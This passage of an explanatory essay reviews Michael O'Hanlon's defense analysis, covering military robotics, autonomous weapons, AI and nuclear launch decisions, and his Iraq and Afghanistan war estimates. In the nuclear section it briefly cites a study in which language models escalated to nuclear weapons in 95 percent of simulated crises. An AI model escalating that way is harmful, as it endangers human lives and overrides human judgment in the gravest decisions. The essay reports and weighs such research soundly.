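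The UUVs would also have to get through the Irbe Strait unnoticed. The strait is the main way into the Gulf of Riga, and it is about 17 miles wide with NATO members on both sides. Russia could instead block the strait itself with fewer than half as many UUVs.

O'Hanlon argues that a fairly poor country could slow down a much richer one, and the arithmetic supports that. He does not claim that Russia would win. NATO could attack the UUVs before Russia released them, send its own robots to hunt them, or land its troops in Germany or the Netherlands and continue by road and rail. Finland and Sweden have also joined the alliance since he wrote, which gives it more ports and coastline.

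### What has happened since

The war in Ukraine has borne out his forecast for robotics sooner than he expected. In 2018 he described drones as important only in niche areas of warfare. By most estimates they now cause the majority of casualties in Ukraine, and many cost a few hundred dollars. At sea, Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, has used explosive drone boats to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast. That is close to what O'Hanlon imagined off Riga, with the weaker side doing the blocking.

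He also predicted that small drones would attack parked aircraft, since a little explosive in the right place can ruin a wing or an engine. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them against bombers at several air bases. Human operators guided those drones, however. Swarms as he defines them, in which drones share information and choose their own line of attack, have not yet played a large part in any war.

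AI has been used mainly to find targets. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) describes how both sides used it in that year's war between the United States and Iran. AI helped American forces sort through the more than 10,000 targets they struck in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to track tankers and helicopters, and it fired thousands of drones and missiles. American drones circled overhead to spot hidden launchers when they appeared.

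O'Hanlon expected automated cyberattacks that would keep adjusting to the defenses they met. That forecast is harder for outsiders to check because, as he points out, governments classify much of what they know about weaknesses in military software.

Other forecasts look worse. O'Hanlon thought rail guns might soon replace the traditional guns on some large ships, but the US Navy stopped developing its rail gun in 2021. He mentioned a laser that would protect fighter aircraft, with a prototype due by 2021, but the Air Force ended that program without flying one. Ground-based lasers have done better, and Israel received its first Iron Beam air defense laser at the end of 2025. O'Hanlon was too cautious about rockets. He had seen many earlier promises of cheap spaceflight fail, so he considered a 25 percent cut in launch costs more realistic than the 75 percent that SpaceX promised. SpaceX's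 prices have since undercut those of older American rockets by far more than 25 percent.

### Weapons that decide when to fire

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, said the country was about ten years from being able to build a robot that could decide whom to kill, but had no plans to do so. O'Hanlon expects armed forces will nevertheless let some machines decide when to use force, because waiting for a person to approve each shot will be too slow. He sees serious risks in this and wants careful legal and ethical oversight. He says even a country that avoided using such weapons to attack might want them for defense, such as a swarm to shield Seoul from North Korean artillery.

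He doubts that arms control will prevent any of this. Russia opposes limits, and the United States has strong reasons of its own to want autonomous weapons. Limits would also be hard to verify, because software determines whether the same drone waits for an operator's permission or acts without it, and satellite images can't show the difference. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reaches a similar judgment about agreements to restrict AI in nuclear forces, and recommends that countries also set limits for themselves.

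O'Hanlon's own work suggests he may be too pessimistic. In his retrospective he credits the Chemical Weapons Convention with holding back research and production, even though Russia seems to have broken it. He also says that the major nuclear powers have respected the ban on nuclear tests since the 1990s, even though the treaty never came into force, and that their restraint has impeded new work on warheads. So an agreement can slow a weapon's development even if some countries cheat. But both treaties cover weapons that most armies could do without, and after Ukraine few people would say that about drones.

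### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the exception. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war. In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, O'Hanlon calls this an excellent decision and supports his view by citing three Cold War crises in which one person's judgment mattered a great deal.

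During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missiles. He chose a naval blockade and secret diplomacy instead. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Two months later NATO practiced for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, loading dummy warheads onto aircraft. The Soviet Union could not tell that they were fake and readied real ones. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised his superiors not to respond in kind.

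O'Hanlon argues that in each case, an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen to attack, or at least to raise the alert level. He would extend the ban to conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons, because the air strikes proposed in 1962 could also have started a nuclear war.

The examples prove less than they seem to. Kennedy's advisers were human, and most of them wanted to bomb. Nobody knows what an AI system would have done, and one that could reason about the size of an attack might have reached Petrov's conclusion. O'Hanlon concedes that a very good system might sometimes show more restraint than people. Some newer evidence supports him. Singer cites a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises.

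Singer, who writes about the future of war, still thinks the worry is misplaced. He argues that no president would let a computer make the most important decision of his life, and that dictators are even less willing to share power. So in his view, Biden and Xi gave up something neither had wanted. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* likewise calls their statement "low-hanging fruit". In his essay for AI Frontiers, Singer says he would prefer limits on hypersonic missiles, which can cut the time for a human decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten.

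That would be a more useful agreement if anyone could negotiate it, but Singer is too confident that leaders will always keep control. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent and suggests that automated launch might appeal to a weaker nuclear power that is falling behind. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first few minutes of an attack has a reason to automate launch, and Washington and Beijing do not share that reason.

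O'Hanlon traces the Biden–Xi agreement to five years of unofficial talks on AI and national security, convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings has an obvious interest in that account. If Singer is right that the concession was easy, the talks may have achieved less than O'Hanlon suggests, although someone still had to draft the agreement and persuade each government that the other would sign.

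## What has he argued about the use of force, and what is his record?

O'Hanlon supported the American wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also thought the government went into Kosovo and Iraq with too few forces and too little idea of what to do if things went badly.

He first made that complaint with Ivo Daalder in *Winning Ugly* (2000), their book on Kosovo. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanian majority. President Clinton publicly ruled out a ground war, and NATO expected the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to give in within days. He held out for 78 days, while his forces drove more than 800,000 people from Kosovo. Daalder and O'Hanlon thought the war was just and that NATO won it, but they thought the allies should have started with more aircraft and kept open the threat of invasion. The foreign policy scholar Michael Mandelbaum called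 the war "a perfect failure" because life got much worse for the people NATO wanted to protect. That was true in the spring of 1999, but most of the refugees went home that summer.

### Warnings about Iraq

After the Taliban fell in late 2001, some Americans wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein the same way, with air power, special forces and local rebels. That December, O'Hanlon and Philip Gordon argued in Brookings' *A Tougher Target* that this would not work. The Taliban had never had more than 40,000 troops. Iraq had 400,000, including about 100,000 in elite units that would probably fight hard, and its opposition was weak and divided. They thought an invasion would take at least 100,000 to 200,000 American ground troops.

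They based their estimate for the occupation on Bosnia, where NATO had started with 40,000 to 50,000 troops and still had 20,000. Iraq had six times as many people, so it might need 250,000 troops at first and more than 100,000 five years later.

Kenneth Adelman, a former arms control official, answered that the war would be a "cakewalk". Gordon and O'Hanlon recount in Brookings' *No Easy Victory* that he mocked their numbers as overkill. O'Hanlon still favored deterrence over war. *Should the War on Terrorism Target Iraq?*, a Brookings policy brief from January 2002, recommended that the United States announce it would overthrow Saddam if he supported terrorist networks or gave them weapons of mass destruction.

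In the fall of 2002 O'Hanlon told a forum at the American Enterprise Institute that 150,000 US troops might have to stay in Iraq for five years. This was very close to the actual number in the spring of 2008, which was about the same. But in October 2002 he gave Congress a much lower figure. In *War Against Saddam's Regime* (Brookings), his testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, he estimated that the occupation would need 100,000 to 250,000 troops in its first year. He assumed that only 15 to 25 percent of them, or 15,000 to 60,000, would be American, and that this number would fall by about half after five years.

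### How many Americans would die?

The same testimony included a casualty estimate, which became *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*, a Brookings article published in the journal Orbis in January 2003. O'Hanlon knew from the Gulf War forecasts how risky such estimates were. This time he expected fighting in cities, so he scaled up the casualties from two much smaller urban battles.

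One comparison was with the American invasion of Panama in 1989, in which 23 Americans died fighting a force of 4,400. Iraq's military was about 90 times as large, so at the same ratio roughly 2,000 Americans would die. If only Iraq's elite units fought hard, the number would be about 500.

The other was the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, where 18 Americans died in a raid by about 160. The first assault on Baghdad might be 50 to 100 times as large, so at the same rate 900 to 1,800 Americans would die in that phase alone. Chemical or biological weapons could raise casualties by 10 to 50 percent.

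O'Hanlon's final estimate was 100 to 5,000 American deaths, with the lower half of that range more likely. The range was wide because nobody knew whether the Iraqi army would fight, and scaling up casualties from Panama could not predict this.

| O'Hanlon's estimate before the war | What happened |
|---|---|
| 100 to 5,000 US deaths in overthrowing Saddam | 148 by May 1, 2003 |
| 100,000 to 250,000 occupation troops in the first year | About 150,000 to 170,000 |
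| 15 to 25 percent of those troops American | More than 80 percent |
| $25 billion to $75 billion for the invasion, then $5 billion to $20 billion a year | Nearly $330 billion by mid-2007 |

The death toll for the invasion, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a small defense research group, was near the bottom of O'Hanlon's range. He was estimating deaths from the overthrow of Saddam. Almost 4,500 Americans had died in Iraq by the end of 2011, but most of them died after the overthrow, in the kind of long war he had told Congress was "extremely unlikely". The later deaths therefore do not confirm his warning that thousands might die, although some people have taken them that way.

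His error about money was larger. His cost estimates come from a Brookings memo, *Overthrowing Saddam*, which assumed that 10,000 to 40,000 Americans would stay at first. Even his highest figures add up to about $155 billion by mid-2007, less than half the actual spending Michael Massing reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *The War Expert* (2007). O'Hanlon badly overestimated how much of the job other countries would do, though he was roughly right about its size.

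### Why he supported the invasion

O'Hanlon's testimony contained a good case against invading. He pointed out that Saddam often backed down when threats were clear. Saddam had not used chemical weapons in 1991, after American officials warned him of the consequences, and he had pulled his troops away from Kuwait in 1994. O'Hanlon wanted to give him a final ultimatum to disarm and go to war only if he refused. He also said he could accept inspections that reliably stopped Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon, even if they might miss some chemical and biological weapons.

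By February 2003, inspectors had been back in Iraq for more than two months and had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. O'Hanlon still supported war in *A Time for War*, a Brookings column for The Washington Times. He wrote that Saddam was not giving up his banned weapons, so the United States would soon have to lead a coalition to disarm him. He also argued that people like him, who had urged Bush to go through the United Nations, should now support the president because Bush had done so. That month, he told Bill O'Reilly on Fox News that he had "not much doubt" about going to war.

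In October he had also demanded that Iraq hand over its chemical and biological weapons, which it no longer had. Most Western intelligence agencies also wrongly believed that Iraq still had them. But O'Hanlon had believed this even when he argued that Saddam could be deterred, so nothing the inspectors found had weakened that argument.

### The Iraq Index

Later that year O'Hanlon and Adriana Lins de Albuquerque, a research assistant, started the Iraq Index, a running collection of statistics on the Brookings website. Supporters and opponents of the war were each quoting the facts that suited them. O'Hanlon (2003), writing with Lins de Albuquerque in The National Interest, proposed instead to follow all the relevant numbers month by month, whichever side they helped.

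On security, the index covered attacks on American troops, American deaths, the size of the Iraqi security forces and the murder rate in Baghdad. On the economy, it covered oil, electricity and unemployment. Politics was harder to measure, so the index used opinion polls as an imperfect substitute. Most of the early figures came from the Pentagon and the occupation authority. O'Hanlon warned that numbers had misled Americans in Vietnam, where the army counted enemy dead without knowing how fast the enemy was recruiting, but he thought some data were better than none.

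Their first reading of the data was too hopeful. They found "grounds for guarded optimism" and expected the number of insurgents to fall, even though the index already showed attacks rising. They reasoned that American troops were killing and capturing many insurgents, who had no ideology that would attract new recruits. A year later, O'Hanlon reported estimates that the resistance had grown from 5,000 committed fighters to nearly 20,000.

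The figures for Iraqi forces had a different weakness. They counted soldiers but did not measure whether those soldiers would fight, which is much harder to find out. The count rose from zero in April 2003 to 85,500 in October, which looked like rapid progress, but in 2005 most American officers still considered the Iraqi army a disaster.

The index became one of the best-known sources on the war. The New York Times printed excerpts about every three months from 2004 to 2012, and Brookings started similar indexes for Afghanistan and Pakistan. People who disagreed with O'Hanlon could use his numbers without accepting his conclusions.

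### The 2007 trip

In January 2007 President Bush announced the surge, an increase in US troops in Iraq and a new strategy of protecting civilians. O'Hanlon supported it that month in an article, "A Skeptic's Case for the Surge". In July he and Kenneth Pollack, a Brookings colleague and former CIA analyst, spent eight days in Iraq to see how the surge was going.

In *Stability in Iraq* (2007), which The New York Times ran as "A War We Just Might Win", Pollack and O'Hanlon were surprised by how much had improved. Civilian deaths were down by about a third, though still very high. In Ramadi, where marines had been fighting for every yard a few months earlier, they walked the streets without body armor. In Mosul and Tal Afar, only hundreds of American troops remained because Iraqi forces had taken over. But the National Police were "mostly a disaster", and Iraq's politicians were not making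 the compromises that a lasting peace required. Pollack and O'Hanlon thought Congress should continue the surge into 2008.

The article described them as analysts who had "harshly criticized" the administration's "miserable handling of Iraq", which made their good news more persuasive. Vice President Cheney went further on television, calling them "strong critics of the war" (Common Dreams, 2007).

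Glenn Greenwald, then a columnist for Salon, thought this was a fraud. In *The truth behind the Pollack-O'Hanlon trip to Iraq* (2007), he pointed out that both men had supported the invasion and the surge. He argued that O'Hanlon was no more a critic of the administration than neoconservatives such as Bill Kristol, who had also complained about its tactics. He also objected that the American military had planned the trip and chosen most of the Iraqis the two men met, which the article did not mention. They had spent only two hours in Mosul.

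O'Hanlon had given Greenwald most of this evidence himself. Greenwald (2007) posted a long transcript of his conversation with O'Hanlon in *"Interview" with Anthony Cordesman*. The post also includes a much shorter transcript with Cordesman, a military analyst on the same trip, who hung up on Greenwald. O'Hanlon said he would not call himself a critic of the war. He agreed that he had not heard a representative range of Iraqi opinion, and that he had based what he wrote about Iraqi commanders in places like Mosul on what American officers told him. He said that if the article should have disclosed the military's role, he apologized for leaving it out. But he also said that he had pressed the officers hard, and that he trusted them more because they were willing to admit problems.

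*Iraq Trip Report* (O'Hanlon and Pollack, 2007), a longer account published in August, did name the military as the trip's sponsor in its second sentence. O'Hanlon and Pollack also admitted that they had little ability to judge the mood of ordinary Iraqis, because American soldiers were nearly always present.

O'Hanlon answered his critics in Brookings' *The Work Behind Our Iraq Views*, published in The Washington Post on August 25. He wrote that he drew his conclusions from years of study as well as the trip, and from officers who had often told him privately when a strategy was failing. He also said he had warned before the war that it would not be a cakewalk. He called the Pentagon's estimate of the fall in deaths imprecise and conceded that nobody knew how Iraqi commanders would behave once the Americans left.

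### Had he been a harsh critic?

O'Hanlon had criticized the planning of the Iraq occupation since at least 2004. In *Iraq Without a Plan*, an essay the Hoover Institution published late that year, he called it the worst-planned American mission since Somalia, and perhaps since Lebanon in 1983. He compared the war plan to medical malpractice and argued that some officers should have leaked their objections or resigned. That May, he and James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser, had urged the government to announce an end to the current deployment by the end of 2005, according to The Nation's *For, Against & For The War*. O'Hanlon told Greenwald that they wanted to leave 30,000 to 50,000 troops in place.

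So the sentence in The New York Times was accurate, and Greenwald was wrong to treat O'Hanlon's criticism as quibbling over tactics. But readers would reasonably have taken the sentence to mean that two opponents of the war had changed their minds. O'Hanlon made this worse by saying on television that he had been a critic "all along", although he had called the invasion plan very good in April 2003 and spent most of that year saying that the occupation was going fairly well.

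Greenwald's complaint about the trip is stronger. Readers needed to know who had arranged the meetings, and explaining this would have taken only one more sentence. This is true even though any visitor to a war zone needs protection and a defense analyst has good reason to talk to soldiers.

### What happened next

The military judgment in the 2007 article held up well. By late 2008 monthly civilian deaths had fallen by more than three-quarters from early 2007, and American deaths fell from about 900 in 2007 to about 300 in 2008. How much of this the surge caused is still in dispute. Sunni tribes had begun to turn against al-Qaeda before most of the new troops arrived, a shift that O'Hanlon and Pollack attributed partly to good luck. The Shiite leader Moktada al-Sadr declared a ceasefire in August 2007, and by then militias had already driven many Sunnis and Shiites out of mixed neighborhoods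 in Baghdad.

Mosul fared worse. Al-Qaeda fighters regrouped there as they lost ground elsewhere, and by early 2008 the city was their main urban stronghold. The last American troops left Iraq in December 2011. In June 2014 the Islamic State, a successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul from a much larger Iraqi force. The units that collapsed included the army's 2nd Division, one of four that the trip report had praised by name.

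O'Hanlon and Pollack had warned that Iraqi forces might split along ethnic and religious lines once the Americans began to leave, and that the strategy would probably fail without a political settlement. In 2007 O'Hanlon suggested "soft partition", with largely self-governing Kurdish, Sunni and Shiite regions, partly because each would be easier to police. Most Iraqi leaders outside Kurdistan rejected the idea. He was right about the risks, but the surge was supposed to give Iraq's politicians time to reach a settlement, and they never reached one that lasted.

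In The National Interest in May 2008, O'Hanlon gave himself seven out of ten for his predictions about Iraq. He counted his initial support for the war among his mistakes, given how poorly the administration had prepared for the aftermath. He had already told Greenwald that he was wrong about Saddam's weapons and too optimistic in 2003, and that he almost certainly would not have supported the invasion had he known the weapons did not exist. Seven may be fair as a count of predictions, but it seems high for an analyst who got the most important decision wrong.

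### Afghanistan

O'Hanlon applied much the same thinking to Afghanistan. In *Toughing It Out in Afghanistan* (2010), he and Hassina Sherjan, an Afghan American living in Kabul, defended President Obama's decision to send more troops, protect the population and build up Afghan forces that could eventually take over. American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000. By 2019 he wanted to keep 5,000 troops in the country for five more years, to prevent a Taliban victory at a cost the United States could bear. President Biden withdrew them all in 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul that August. In O'Hanlon's defense, the government rejected his plan for a small, long mission. But the Afghan army collapsed within weeks after almost 20 years of American training, so its ability to take over was always more doubtful than the 2010 strategy assumed.

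### Small attacks by large powers

His later books are mostly about avoiding wars. *The Senkaku Paradox* (2019) is named after a group of islands that Japan controls and China claims. If China seized one, a treaty would oblige the United States to help Japan, but doing so could lead to nuclear war over an uninhabited island. Doing nothing would worry every American ally. Russia would create the same problem if it seized a village in the Baltic states, the case behind his scenario for robotic submarines off Riga.

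O'Hanlon recommends a response between these extremes. The United States and its allies would impose heavy economic sanctions, move more forces into the region and perhaps take limited military action elsewhere, but would not immediately try to retake the land. They would prepare in advance for a long economic fight, for example by stockpiling important minerals and finding other sources of gas for Europe.

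The obvious objection is that the attacker keeps the territory it took. A government that wants territory badly enough may accept the sanctions and later take a little more. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports this worry, since very heavy sanctions did not make it withdraw. However, Ukraine was not a treaty ally. Europe's scramble to replace Russian gas also showed that O'Hanlon was right to call for early preparation.

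### Resolute restraint

In *The Art of War in an Age of Peace* (2021), O'Hanlon argues for a strategy he calls "resolute restraint", in which the United States would firmly defend its existing allies but be slow to add new ones or to use force where its main interests are not at stake. He would negotiate an arrangement in which Ukraine and Georgia stayed out of NATO and Russia agreed to respect their security. He also wants more attention to dangers such as pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and divisions within American society.

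People who favor a smaller American role doubt that this is restraint. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT who argued for such a role in *Restraint* (2014), would bring American troops home from Europe, while O'Hanlon would keep every existing alliance. Supporters of NATO expansion, on the other hand, can point out that Ukraine was officially neutral in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. This objection is harder for O'Hanlon to answer, because his plan for Ukraine depends on Russia keeping the kind of promise it has already broken.

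### 250 years of American strategy

In his history *To Dare Mighty Things*, published in January 2026, O'Hanlon (2026) argues that the United States has been ambitious and assertive since the Revolution, and mostly successful, with two oceans and friendly neighbors to protect it. He writes that Americans think their country is more peaceful than it is and need to understand this "national DNA" to stay safe. He borrows the idea that the United States is a "dangerous nation" from the historian Robert Kagan. Kagan and General David Petraeus, who commanded the surge, joined him at the Brookings (2026) launch event.

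National character can be made to fit almost any outcome, so it doesn't help much in predicting what a country will do next. Even if the United States is assertive by nature, Congress passed laws in the 1930s to keep it out of foreign wars, and the US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939.

O'Hanlon's other main claim is that the United States has had no single "way of war". He considers this fortunate, since old methods may not suit new conflicts. The historian Russell Weigley argued in *The American Way of War* (1973) that, from the Civil War on, American strategists came to prefer destroying the enemy's forces outright. His account fits Grant's campaigns and the world wars well, but it fits Kosovo poorly, since NATO won there without destroying the Serbian army. It fits the surge even less, because the commanders put protecting civilians ahead of killing insurgents.
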